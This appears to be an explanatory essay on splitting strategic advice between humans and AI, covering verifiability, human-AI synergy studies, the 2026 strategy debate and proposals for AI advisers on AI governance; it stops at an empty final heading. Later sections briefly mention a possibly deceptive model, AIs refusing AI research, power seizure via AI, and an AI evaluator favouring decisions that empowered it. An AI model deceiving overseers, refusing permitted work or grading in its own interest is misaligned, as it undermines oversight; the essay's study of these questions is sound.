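# Dividing Strategic Advice Between Humans and AI, and What Centaur Chess Shows

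## What strategic advice consists of and how it might be shared with AI

Strategic advice is advice on which course to take when the outcome is uncertain, others will react and the goals may conflict. Examples include advising a general on whether to attack, a company on whether to enter a new market, or a government on how to regulate a new technology. Until recently, such advice came almost entirely from people, such as ministers, staff officers and consultants. As AI systems have become better at research and calculation, some writers have proposed splitting the work. AI would do the parts that someone can check, such as forecasts and cost estimates, while humans would define the question, decide what matters most and put the parts together.

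Chess comes up often in this discussion. Chess engines, the programs that play or analyse the game, overtook the best humans in the 1990s, and in 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov tried a form of chess in which each player consulted one. People now use the word centaur for a human and a machine that decide together in this way, with the human able to overrule the machine. The security expert Bruce Schneier treats chess as the pattern for other fields in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He writes that a good human with a good computer could for a while beat either one alone, but then the best computer won by itself. He expects "fact-based" tasks to go the same way and value judgments to stay with humans. It is debatable how far chess supports this forecast, because a chess game ends in a result that both players accept, and a strategy often does not.

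### The parts of a piece of advice

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), a published debate by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, contains differing definitions of strategy. The management scholar Felipe Csaszar describes it as choosing present actions that create superior future value. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes it as deciding on future actions under uncertainty and in competition with others. Csaszar's definition makes foresight central and assumes that everyone knows what counts as value, which is a fair assumption for many firms but a poor one for most governments.

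Decision analysts, who study how to make choices methodically, have long divided decisions into parts. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six: a frame, alternatives, information, values, the reasoning that combines them, and a commitment to act. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) trains natural resource managers in a related method that combines scientific predictions with society's values.

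An adviser does not need the commitment to act, which belongs to whoever takes the advice. It helps to divide information into forecasts and cost estimates, because people check the two in different ways. That leaves six components of advice, each of which someone can produce separately. Framing means deciding what the question is, which options count and what to leave out. The next three are generating options, forecasting what would happen under each, and estimating what each would cost. Weighing values means judging how much one outcome matters compared with another. Integration combines all of this into one recommendation.

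Suppose a government has to decide whether to halt the training of a new AI model for six months. The case is invented, but similar measures are already under discussion. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the US government shut down or restrict risky models. That same summer, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) followed the letter with proposals for domestic regulation.

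The government's adviser would have to supply all six components. A component is verifiable if a test or later events can show whether it was right, without anyone having to trust whoever produced it.

| Component | In the example | Can anyone score it? | How soon, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Is the question about training, release or an international agreement? Which models count as new? | No | No date and no agreed judge |
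| Generating options | A full halt, a limit on computing power, compulsory outside testing, no action | Partly: a check can rule an option out | Days or weeks; lawyers and engineers |
| Forecasting | How far will the best Chinese model trail the best American one after six months? | Yes, for the course that the government takes | Six months; an independent tester of models |
| Estimating costs | Spending on inspectors; the company's lost revenue | Spending yes, lost revenue hardly | After the fiscal year; a budget office |
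| Weighing values | How much delay to medical research is a lower risk of catastrophe worth? | No | Voters can object at an election, which is a different thing from a score |
| Integration | Halt or do not halt | The arithmetic yes, the recommendation hardly | The arithmetic at once, by anyone; the rest perhaps never |

Experts can show that a strategic option is flawed, but they cannot prove that it is a good one. A lawyer can show that a proposed halt exceeds the government's powers, and an engineer can show that nobody would be able to detect a breach of it. Neither can certify that the best option is on the list. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with the same problem in training AI models, where a failed check is evidence that a solution is wrong but a pass does not establish that it is right.

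Forecasts seem the easiest component to score, but a forecast of what a policy would do can be scored only if the policy is adopted. For example, one objection to a halt is that China would pull ahead. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train their own on and worse algorithms to steal. An adviser could forecast the size of the gap at a given date, but if the government does not order the halt, nobody will learn how large the gap would have been under one.

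The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which tells the US Congress what bills would cost, has had this problem for decades. Elmendorf (2013), then its director, explained in *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* that the office reviews its projections after every fiscal year. But most of its cost estimates are for bills that never pass, so nobody can determine how accurate they were. Even when a bill does pass, its cost often can't be separated from the rest of a larger account. Medicare Part D, a prescription drug benefit, was a rare exception because its spending was recorded separately. The office projected that it would cost $552 billion through 2013, and later put the figure at $358 billion, about 35 percent less. Totals are easier to check than single bills. CBO (2026) found that the actual federal deficit, excluding customs duties, was $13 billion larger than it had projected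 in January 2025. In the example, spending on inspectors would be like Part D, a new item that an auditor can look up. The company's lost revenue would be as hard to check as the cost of a typical bill, since it is the difference between the company's actual revenue and what it would have earned otherwise.

A small calculation shows what integration involves. Suppose the forecasters put the chance of a serious accident at 3 percent without the halt and 2 percent with it, and the halt would cost $40 billion. The halt lowers the chance by 0.01, so on these numbers alone it is worth its price if avoiding the accident is worth more than $40 billion divided by 0.01, or $4 trillion. Anyone can check the division, but whether avoiding the accident is worth that much is a value judgment, and two advisers who agree on every forecast and cost may give opposite recommendations because of it. The calculation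 also leaves out anything the framing omitted, such as what the government will do after the six months. The outcome won't help much in judging the advice either, because there will most likely be no accident whichever course the government takes.

### Why the checkable parts suit machines

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, explains that for many tasks nobody can easily demonstrate how to reach the right answer, but a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by running tests on a piece of code. That check lets the model find its own way to the answer. Anyone thinking of relying on the model can also use the check to measure how good the model is.

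*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives five conditions that make a check much more useful for training: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a program can check many at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions from better to worse. The essay's example of a task that fails is inventing a diet, because anyone can propose one in a sentence but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Proposing a six-month halt is similar. A precisely worded forecast about the halt comes closer to meeting the conditions, but checking it takes half a year rather than seconds. Developers can partly avoid that delay by training on questions whose answers they already know. A judgment about how much avoiding an accident is worth fails the first condition, because people don't agree on what a good answer is.

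Where no such check exists, developers can train on people's ratings of the model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the two methods as complementary. Subjective or context-dependent tasks still need human feedback, and even checkable scores usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. In the strategy debate, the management scholar Mari Sako calls many strategic tasks "hard to learn" because no simple rule connects an action with its outcome and too much depends on context. Csaszar would use AI where outcomes are verifiable and feedback is quick, and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. He also urges the field to make more of strategy verifiable.

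Models still produce a frame or a recommendation whenever a user asks, and Hullman notes that they are useful for pointing out gaps in a vaguely defined problem. But it is hard to know whether the frame or recommendation is any good.

### Three reasons for leaving the rest to humans

People who want humans to keep framing, value judgments and integration often fail to separate three reasons. Humans may do these things better than AI, they may be entitled to do them regardless of who does them better, or nobody may yet be able to test whether AI does them well. Keith Douglas, a reader who commented on Schneier's essay, saw the problem with leaving the reason vague. People once thought only humans could play grandmaster chess, and if they reserve other work for humans because "we're better at this", they need to know what to do when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical or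 political matter.

Superior human skill is the reason for keeping work with people that is most exposed to progress in AI, since the next model may remove it. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of jobs drawn from 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. Respondents supported automating 30 percent of occupations in the first case and 58 percent in the second, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. For a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, the better AI made no difference. The survey suggests that some objections to automation depend on how well AI performs and others would remain however well it performed, though answers about an imagined AI cannot show which objections are sound.

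Entitlement to make a decision does not depend on accuracy. An elected government may weigh new medicines against the risk of an accident because it answers to the people who will live with the result. A machine would not gain that right by weighing them more consistently. Sako also separates what is feasible from what is desirable, but doubts that anyone would find it "morally repugnant" for AI to do strategy work. If Sako is right, the case for human entitlement has to rest on accountability. That case is strong for value judgments and very weak for forecasts. Framing falls in between, because whoever decides which options count also decides, to some extent, whose interests come up.

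The lack of a test is a reason to leave framing to humans, but it holds only until someone finds a good way to score framing. That could happen next year without any improvement in AI, or not at all, however much AI improves. The lack of a test also weakens the claim that humans are better at framing. If nobody can score an AI's framing of the six-month halt, nobody can score a minister's either, so the claim is mostly untested.

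### Better than the human, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways a human and an AI can do better by working on the same component together. Augmentation means they do better than the human alone, and synergy means they do better than whichever of the two is better alone. In one set of experiments in the review, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer 69 percent. This was augmentation of 14 points but not synergy, because the AI alone did 4 points better. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI again scored 73, and the two together reached 90, a synergy of 9 points.

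The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. A human gains on the AI by correcting its wrong answers and loses by overriding its right ones:

accuracy together − accuracy of the AI = share of cases where the AI was wrong and the final answer right − share of cases where the AI was right and the final answer wrong

This balance was −4 points for the hotel reviews and +17 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive formal conditions for synergy in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and conclude that it depends on either partner's ability to identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a dominance trap, in which an AI's large advantage can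 weaken the human's habit of correcting it.

Results like the one for birds are in the minority. Across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that humans and AI together beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison with 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar gain of 0.53 and shortfall of 0.35. All these experiments used tasks with a score, so they don't provide direct evidence about framing or value judgments.

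The experiments also differ from the proposal to split advice by component. In most of the earlier ones, the human and the AI each answered the whole question and the human made the final decision. Only three assigned separate subtasks in advance, which is too few to show whether dividing the work helps. The newer analysis finds more synergy in experiments where humans and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

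To judge a partnership between a human and an AI, in chess or in government, one can ask what the human added to what the machine would have done alone, how long that contribution lasted as the machine improved, and whether the human could tell when the machine was wrong. The earlier experiments give some reason to worry about how long a human contribution lasts. Combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than the better partner alone when the human was stronger, but 0.54 worse when the AI was stronger.

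People seem to need practice with known results to notice errors. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures, found higher synergy in studies where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations tended to be associated with positive synergy when participants also received this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. A government that orders a six-month halt would get such feedback late on its forecasts and spending, and would get none on its framing.

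## The 2026 debate over making business strategy checkable

In August 2025 the University of Utah and the journal *Strategy Science* held a conference on whether AI can do strategy. Seven panellists debated the question and then wrote short essays, which Chatterji and colleagues published together in March 2026. The essays are mostly about companies choosing markets, products and acquisitions. Csaszar thinks AI can do strategy once researchers find ways to score it. Most of the others think AI will remain unable to do some important part of strategy, or that people should keep doing that part themselves.

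### Csaszar's case for measurement

Csaszar breaks strategic thinking into three mechanisms. Representation is how people picture the problem, search is how they look for courses of action, and aggregation is how they combine different people's judgments. He argues that AI loosens a human limit on each. It can work with models of a market that are too complex for a person to hold in mind, evaluate millions of pairings of a business model with a market, and simulate a panel of experts without the social friction of a real committee. He has in mind a system in which, over several rounds, one AI agent proposes a plan, a second attacks it, a third simulates competitors and a fourth simulates customers. He dismisses as a caricature the idea of a chief executive asking a chatbot what to do.

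He takes chess engines as evidence that this could work. They combine a fairly rough evaluation of each position with a search through billions of moves, and the size of the search makes up for the roughness. But chess developers can also test an evaluation over thousands of games and throw it out if it loses. A company that searches a million business plans with a flawed evaluation will tend to pick plans that the evaluation overrates, and it may take years to find out.

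Csaszar accepts that a learning system needs something like a win or a loss to improve, so he asks for three kinds of measurement. Performance benchmarks would test a model's predictions about cases it has not seen, such as how a share price will react to an announcement or how a product launch will go. In comparative evaluations, experts would rate AI plans against human ones for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Capability assessments would test an AI on what a board would want to know about a future chief executive, including appetite for risk and skill at reasoning about cause and effect.

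Only the performance benchmarks make strategic advice verifiable. Expert ratings require trusting the experts instead of the AI, and capability assessments test the adviser's abilities rather than the advice itself. Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated an AI's business plans above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup accelerator. This shows that investors preferred the AI's plans, but not that the plans would make money.

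Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a test of the first kind in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They used 30 American technology projects that had launched after the models' training data ended and were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Each AI model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, which were used to rank the projects by predicted funds. A group of 346 managers made the same kind of comparison from the same information, and three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects under supervision. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, the humans scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models scored above 0.60. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74 and put about 79 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best human forecaster.

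In Csaszar's own tournament, combining human forecasts with AI ones did not beat the best model alone, so there was no synergy. This matters for his position in the debate because his first proposition is that humans with AI will outperform humans alone on tasks with verifiable outcomes, which would be augmentation rather than synergy.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and money raised in one campaign is weak evidence of whether a company will last. Simulations can quickly score decisions that would take years to play out. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, ran 34 models through a business exercise that requires players to balance profit from an existing product against investment in a new technology. According to the *BBB Benchmark* page, they masked all identifying terms so that the models could not rely on having read about the exercise. The models had improved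 greatly overall, but the most advanced ones had become worse at managing uncertainty. A simulation's scores, however, depend on which choices its designers decided in advance to reward.

### Whether AI can reach new ideas

The management scholar Teppo Felin thinks measurement will not help, because AI learns from the past and strategy concerns a future that no data describe. Felin imagines a language model trained in 1633 on all the scientific text written by then. It would classify Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun as wrong, because most of its training text contradicted the claim. Felin also objects that models learn what holds on average across a population, whereas a company needs to know what is true of its own case and what its rivals have missed. Felin's evidence includes a study in which disagreement among the judges of startups was the best predictor of success,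 and another in which data tools steered venture capitalists away from unusual companies.

The Kickstarter result does not refute the objection about averages. The money a project raises depends on many backers' choices, so predicting it means predicting what a crowd will choose. A model could be very good at that and still miss an idea that the crowd will not want for another ten years.

Felin's claim that AI cannot go beyond its training text has held up less well, and is false as stated. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) similarly argues that language models cannot make strategic or scientific breakthroughs. But Csaszar and colleagues point to AI systems that now discover physical laws, design proteins and generate new hypotheses on their own. No system could get such results by summarising the consensus in its training text.

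These results leave much open about strategy. Scientists usually know beforehand what they want a new protein to do, so the AI does not have to decide what is worth asking. They can also check its answer by making the protein and testing it in a laboratory. The model of 1633 has no such check because it can only read, but it would have one if it could test Galileo's claim against telescope observations. Unlike a physical law, which stays true once everyone knows it, a market position may also lose its value when rivals copy it.

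AI may also draw people towards questions that already have plenty of data. In the same debate, the sociologist James Evans reports that scientists who adopt AI tools receive 160 percent more citations, but they move towards established areas and the range of their questions shrinks. If companies behave similarly, they may get better answers to a narrower set of questions, even if the AI can produce new ideas.

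### Who sets the question and who checks the answer

Sako objects that Csaszar's three mechanisms start too late, because someone has to decide which problem to solve before anyone searches for options. Sako points out that professional judgment includes formulating the problem, which exam-takers are given. If every company has the same AI, a company's advantage comes from its own way of framing its problem. Csaszar could answer that a better representation of a problem is a better frame, and that AI can supply one. But testing AI on predictions of share prices or product launches would not show whether it had, because someone else has already chosen the question. Csaszar and colleagues themselves list distinctive problem framing among the things that will set companies apart once accurate forecasts are common.

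Hullman sees verification as the bottleneck. A company runs many marketing campaigns and can train a model on which ones worked. But for a large decision that depends on doing something new, it is unclear what would count as a right answer in the training data. Better models may overcome the weaknesses Hullman lists in existing ones, such as a tendency to overlook missing information, but they will not supply those right answers. Hullman adds that companies revise their goals while working out a strategy, so people need to follow the work closely enough to see what the AI has assumed at each step.

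Evans blames the way AI companies present results. Their systems generate several competing arguments, pick one and deliver it as a polished recommendation. He would show users the disagreement instead. In his own experiments, people distinguished true from false information better when opinionated AIs argued in front of them. Csaszar also wants AI agents to argue, but he would have them filter the options too. Filtering works when a score can identify the best option. Without such a score, the AI's choice among the arguments may involve a value judgment that the user never sees.

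Karim Lakhani, who studies AI in companies at Harvard Business School, says the critics compare AI with an ideal strategist who does not exist. Real executives mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. He cites a German study in which experienced dentists had a false-positive rate of about 31 percent and a false-negative rate of about 49 percent. Comparing AI with real practitioners is fair, but researchers could calculate the dentists' error rates only because they could establish the right diagnoses, and nobody has error rates for executives' largest decisions. Lakhani proposes tournaments in which humans, humans with AI, and eventually AI alone would work on the same strategic challenges. He also warns against relaxing when an AI sounds convincing, after a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with some tasks and hurt them on others.

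In a study from the same issue of the journal, researchers compared people with eight language models at finding past cases that resemble a business problem. People often overlooked useful comparisons but rarely applied a wrong one, while the models found most of the useful ones along with many that did not fit. This result supports letting AI propose comparisons and having people reject the bad ones, at least until the models become more selective.

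Aaron Chatterji, who was OpenAI's chief economist but took part as a professor at Duke University, also expects companies to keep people in charge, but his reason is that someone has to answer for whether the strategy succeeds. Better models do not weaken this argument, because it is about who is entitled to decide.

In their introduction to the issue, Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger (2026) predict that AI will take over strategic decisions first where its performance is easiest to measure, however deep the reasoning they require. They give four conditions for handing a decision to AI: people can score it credibly and repeatedly, they can contain or reverse mistakes, they can state what a good result is, and they can assign responsibility. A decision to halt AI training for six months meets most of these conditions poorly, although the government could end the halt early. The halt happens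 once, people disagree about what a good result would be, and voters cannot hold an AI responsible at an election. The editors also warn that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A company that rewarded its AI for the share price reaction to each announcement might get announcements that please investors only for a day.

### What a prediction is worth without judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) set out an economic model behind the split before the debate began. It treats AI as a technology that makes prediction easy and examines how this affects the value of human judgment. Prediction means working out which state of the world will occur, while judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. A bank's software can predict whether a card payment is fraudulent, but unless the prediction is certain,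 the bank also needs to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer and to let a thief through.

Suppose a company knows that entering a market will gain it $10 million if technical standard A becomes dominant and lose it $10 million if standard B does, because its product works well with A and badly with B. Each standard has an even chance, and staying out earns 0. Without a forecast, entering is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 on average, in millions of dollars, the same as staying out. With a perfect forecast, the company enters only when A is going to win, which raises the average to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the forecast is worth $5 million.

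Now suppose the company has no idea which standard suits its product. The forecaster correctly tells it that A will win. Entering still has an even chance of gaining or losing $10 million, so the forecast alone is worth nothing. Knowing that the product suits A would also be worth nothing if the company could not predict the winner, but the two together are worth $5 million.

In the published model, the risky action can also pay off in both states or in neither, so judgment sometimes helps by itself. Suppose the numbers stay the same and entry has a separate 50% chance of paying off under each standard. Entry then has a 25% chance of paying off whichever standard wins. Judgment alone is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, prediction alone is still worth 0, and both together are worth 5.

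Judgment also takes time. Suppose the company has a chance λ in each period of working out what entry would pay, and a gain that comes one period later keeps only a fraction δ of its value. Agrawal and colleagues' formula multiplies the 5 by λ / (1 − δ(1 − λ)). If δ is 0.9, a company with an even chance of working it out in each period keeps about 4.5, and one with a 10 percent chance keeps about 2.6. A forecast saves time because the company doesn't have to think about the standard that will lose, so better forecasts make judgment more valuable when judgment is slow. But even in this model, forecasts and judgment become substitutes when judgment is quick enough, because the company would have thought through both cases anyway.

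In the model, only humans can judge. Agrawal and colleagues defended this assumption in 2019 on the ground that an AI had no way to work out what people want, beyond simple experiments in closed settings. Their term "judgment" covers questions of value, such as how much a bank should mind humiliating a customer who stays after a refused payment. But it also covers questions of fact, such as how many honest customers leave after a refusal. A machine could learn to forecast that from past refusals, so this kind of judgment may move to machines as data accumulate.

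Judgment also doesn't have to stay with the people who exercise it now. In the paper's example, a radiologist predicts from a scan whether a patient has a tumour. If a machine makes that prediction, someone still has to decide whether a biopsy is worthwhile, but a different doctor might make that decision.

### When managers follow an AI's advice

Even good advice does nothing if nobody acts on it. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models a strategist who recommends a choice to a manager. With a certain probability, which Gans calls agreement, the manager follows the recommendation. Otherwise the manager does what seemed best anyway. For a single decision, this gives:

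chance of a right decision = agreement × chance that the strategist is right + (1 − agreement) × chance that the manager is right

Gans illustrates the model with two decisions at a manufacturer. Improving the supply chain involves plenty of data, while entering a new market involves little. The first three columns of figures below are his invented numbers, and the last two follow from the formula.

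| Decision and strategist | Strategist is right | Manager alone is right | Manager follows advice | Right if the strategist advises | Right if the strategist decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, AI | 90% | 80% | 85% | 88.5% | 90% |
| Supply chain, human | 75% | 80% | 70% | 76.5% | 75% |
| New market, AI | 70% | 60% | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| New market, human | 80% | 60% | 80% | 76% | 80% |

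Giving the AI the power to decide would gain only 1.5 percentage points on the supply chain, because managers can see the data behind its advice and mostly follow it. On the new market, it would gain 6 points. Formal authority therefore helps least where the AI is most accurate. Gans's full model also includes the benefit of coordinating different managers' decisions, which makes authority more useful wherever managers often ignore advice.

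Gans concludes that giving the AI authority to decide typically adds most when it has a moderate amount of data, enough to find something useful but not enough to convince managers. With very little data, the AI is too inaccurate for authority to add much, and with a great deal, managers follow its advice anyway. As an example, he suggests letting the AI choose a production technology under human oversight.

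All this rests on the assumption that AI is better with data and humans with ambiguity. Gans acknowledges that this contrast lacks foundation and comes from stereotypes about machines and people. If AI became better than people at judging new markets too, the figures in the last two rows would change, although managers might go on ignoring the AI for some time.

The formula also assumes that managers follow good and bad advice equally often. In the supply chain case, the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time and managers reject 15 percent of its advice. If the rejected advice included every mistake, and managers were still right 80 percent of the time when they decided for themselves, 97 percent of decisions would be right, compared with 90 percent for the AI alone. If they rejected only good advice, the figure would be 87 percent. A supply chain manager can learn within weeks which kinds of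 advice to distrust, but a manager who enters one new market in ten years has little chance to do so.

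## Proposals for AI advice on decisions about advanced AI

A government deciding how to regulate advanced AI is in a worse position than the manager who enters one new market in ten years, because no government has faced the decision before and there may be little time to make it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do researchers' work could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

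The paper gives several reasons why advice may come too late if people build very capable AI before asking it what to do. A group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and would then control the better AI that came afterwards. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The US and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Leaders may also be slow to use good advice, since they already choose advisers partly for loyalty and ideological agreement.

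Researchers disagree about how much of the strategic work humans should do in the meantime. *Which questions can't we punt?* predicts that AI will raise the world's capacity for research on AI strategy a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, and recommends that people work on questions that need an answer before then. One such question is whether AI could seize power before it becomes superhuman, while laws for living alongside superintelligent AI can wait. The essay also suggests that AI may be able to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can devise new ones, which would leave part of framing to humans for longer.

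One reader replied that this argument justifies a discount rather than a rule. If there is a chance p that AI will later redo a piece of work much better, doing it now keeps about 1 − p of its value, which is half at 50 percent and a tenth at 90 percent. Some projects are more than twice as valuable as others, so a 50 percent chance often won't change which to do first. The reader thought that chances above 90 percent would be rare, while one co-author of the essay thought them reasonable for many questions.

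Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out a plan for a rushed handover in which AIs do nearly all the work of managing the risks from AI, including strategy. If people could rely on the AIs for everything except strategic choices, humans would make those choices until later AIs could take over. After that, human work would soon be too slow to compete. Humans would keep only long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth, however good AI became.

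### What AI would do and what people would do

*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three tools that leave the decision to people. The first takes a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, and works out several precise questions that could stand for it. It selects a few, perhaps with the user's help, forecasts the answer to each, and explains how the answers may differ from what the user wanted to know. The forecasts are verifiable, but choosing the precise questions is framing. If the user is worried about defence and the tool forecasts the number of British AI startups, the forecast could be accurate but of no use to them.

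The second tool simulates what might follow from an intervention. The user describes a situation and the intervention, AI plays each of the main actors, and another system, the game master, judges what their decisions lead to. After hundreds of runs, the tool reports which outcomes were common and where small changes made a large difference. Forethought points out that a bias in the game master would distort every run, and that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until then. The third tool searches public information for evidence of the motives behind what companies and governments say and do. It could help an adviser judge whether a rival's promise to pause AI training was sincere, although the facts that matter most are often private.

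Forethought's later note, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), calls the AI an "advisor, not a decision-maker", but says it should challenge the user's framing of the problem when the stakes are high. In one example, the head of an AI company has a new model that is behaving worryingly. The safety team cannot prove that the model is deceptive but recommends a pause, and two rivals are rumoured to be pressing ahead. The note's ideal answer adds options, such as publishing the findings, contacting the rivals, or pausing for 90 days with fixed criteria for resuming. It also warns that the company's belief in its own superior safety may be self-serving, and asks what evidence would be enough for a pause. Given the same example, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly analysed the choice as the executive had described it. The ideal answer is one researcher's opinion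 after a couple of days' work, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, would give AI a larger role. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* proposes making AIs good enough at strategy to see that letting AI build ever more capable AI is too dangerous for now. The AIs would then advise people to agree on a global pause and help them arrange it. In other proposals, AIs would refuse to do such research, but Dai expects companies to treat refusal as a fault and train it away. Dai also thinks strategy may be much easier to teach to AIs than philosophy. Both fields offer little feedback, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and AIs can build on simpler kinds of strategy that developers already know how to train.

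A commenter objected that many people already think building superintelligence now is unwise, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world. If that is right, better analysis will help only by changing what companies and governments do.

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber describes how AI advisers could help people and governments coordinate if three conditions hold. People must trust their advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find out what is true, and different advisers and people must be able to trust one another's reasoning, which Goldhaber calls shared epistemics. With these conditions met, the advisers would warn everyone if runaway AI progress were a real danger, and each person or government would know that the others had received the same warning. AI would assess the risks and suggest stable agreements, while people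 would decide whether to accept them. Goldhaber opposes building advisers to argue for a pause, because they would lose the trust that makes them useful.

A small example with invented numbers shows why the sharing matters. Two governments each choose whether to pause AI development or race. If both pause, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A government that thinks its rival will pause with probability p expects:

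pausing: 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Pausing is better when p is above 2/3. A government can therefore accept its own adviser's warning and still race, because it doubts that its rival has received the same advice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does and both end up with 2 instead of 4. Goldhaber's follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, warns that advisers who disagree about the risks could turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But a government might also value racing alone at 5 because it cares a great deal about winning, and shared methods for finding the truth would not change that value judgment.

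Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting and reasoning at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, would give AI the largest role in strategic advice. Gooen wants "AI intellectuals" that answer whole strategic questions, such as which companies should fire their chief executives or how society should divide its resources. They would frame the problem, weigh the considerations and give a conclusion. People would decide how far to trust them, much as they trust engineers with the wiring of a computer. Gooen thinks respected commentators set a low standard to beat, because they mostly work from public information and few have a measured track record.

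Gooen expects only modest benefits at first. A company whose strategy became 20 percent better might see its profits grow by 0.5 percent, because profits depend so much on how well the strategy is carried out. Gooen has described the field as neglected. In June 2026, Gooen announced that the institute was moving into maintenance mode.

Gooen doubts that AI will improve only where answers are easy to check. Coding models have become better at writing code that is simple and easy to maintain, which no test fully measures. For strategy, Gooen suggests testing whether an AI can predict what particular experts would conclude after thinking for a long time, how well it plays complex strategy games, and whether its arguments are consistent. Each test covers only part of the problem. For example, an AI that predicts experts perfectly will repeat their mistakes.

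### Scoring a strategy by a later grade

Gooen has also suggested a way to score a whole recommendation, in three steps:

1. An AI or a person writes down a recommended strategy today.
2. The people concerned agree that in ten years the AI evaluator they then trust most will grade it on a numerical scale. Alternatively, they wait until an AI reaches a standard that they have set in advance.
3. Forecasting systems predict the grade now.

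The prediction serves as an estimate of how good the strategy is. Suppose the strategy is the six-month halt in AI training, and a forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the evaluator will give it 80 out of 100 and a 40 percent chance of 30. If the penalty for a wrong prediction is the square of the error, the best prediction is the average, 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. If the same forecaster predicts 50 for no halt, the government has some reason to order the halt without waiting ten years.

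The method makes the prediction of the grade verifiable, but not the strategy itself, because the grade is still a judgment. People therefore have to trust the evaluator instead of the original adviser. If the evaluator grades every strategy that suits AI companies 15 points too high, forecasters will score best by predicting the inflated grades.

Even so, an evaluator could grade things that events don't reveal, such as the merits of a halt that the government never ordered. The evaluator could also grade the framing, for example by pointing out an option that everyone had missed.

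To do this well, the evaluator would have to work out what would have happened under the option not chosen. It would also have to separate good advice from good luck by asking what the adviser could have known at the time. Finally, it would need a standard of value. People in 2036 may care more or less about delays to medical research than people do now, so the government would have to say at the start whose priorities count. The government would then have made the value judgment itself, and the evaluator would apply it.

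The strategy may also affect who grades it. If a government decides against a halt and one company pulls far ahead, that company's AI may become the most trusted evaluator, and it would be grading the decision that put it in that position. In the worst case, the strategy leads to a catastrophe and is never graded. Forecasters who expect to be scored only if a grade arrives have no reason to consider that possibility, although it matters most in advice about advanced AI.

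Shorter trials could test part of the idea. An evaluator could grade this year's strategies next year, and a newer evaluator could grade them again the year after. If their grades differed widely, forecasters would lack a consistent grade to predict. If the grades were similar, they would be stable, but both evaluators could still share a bias.

### Where the advice could fail

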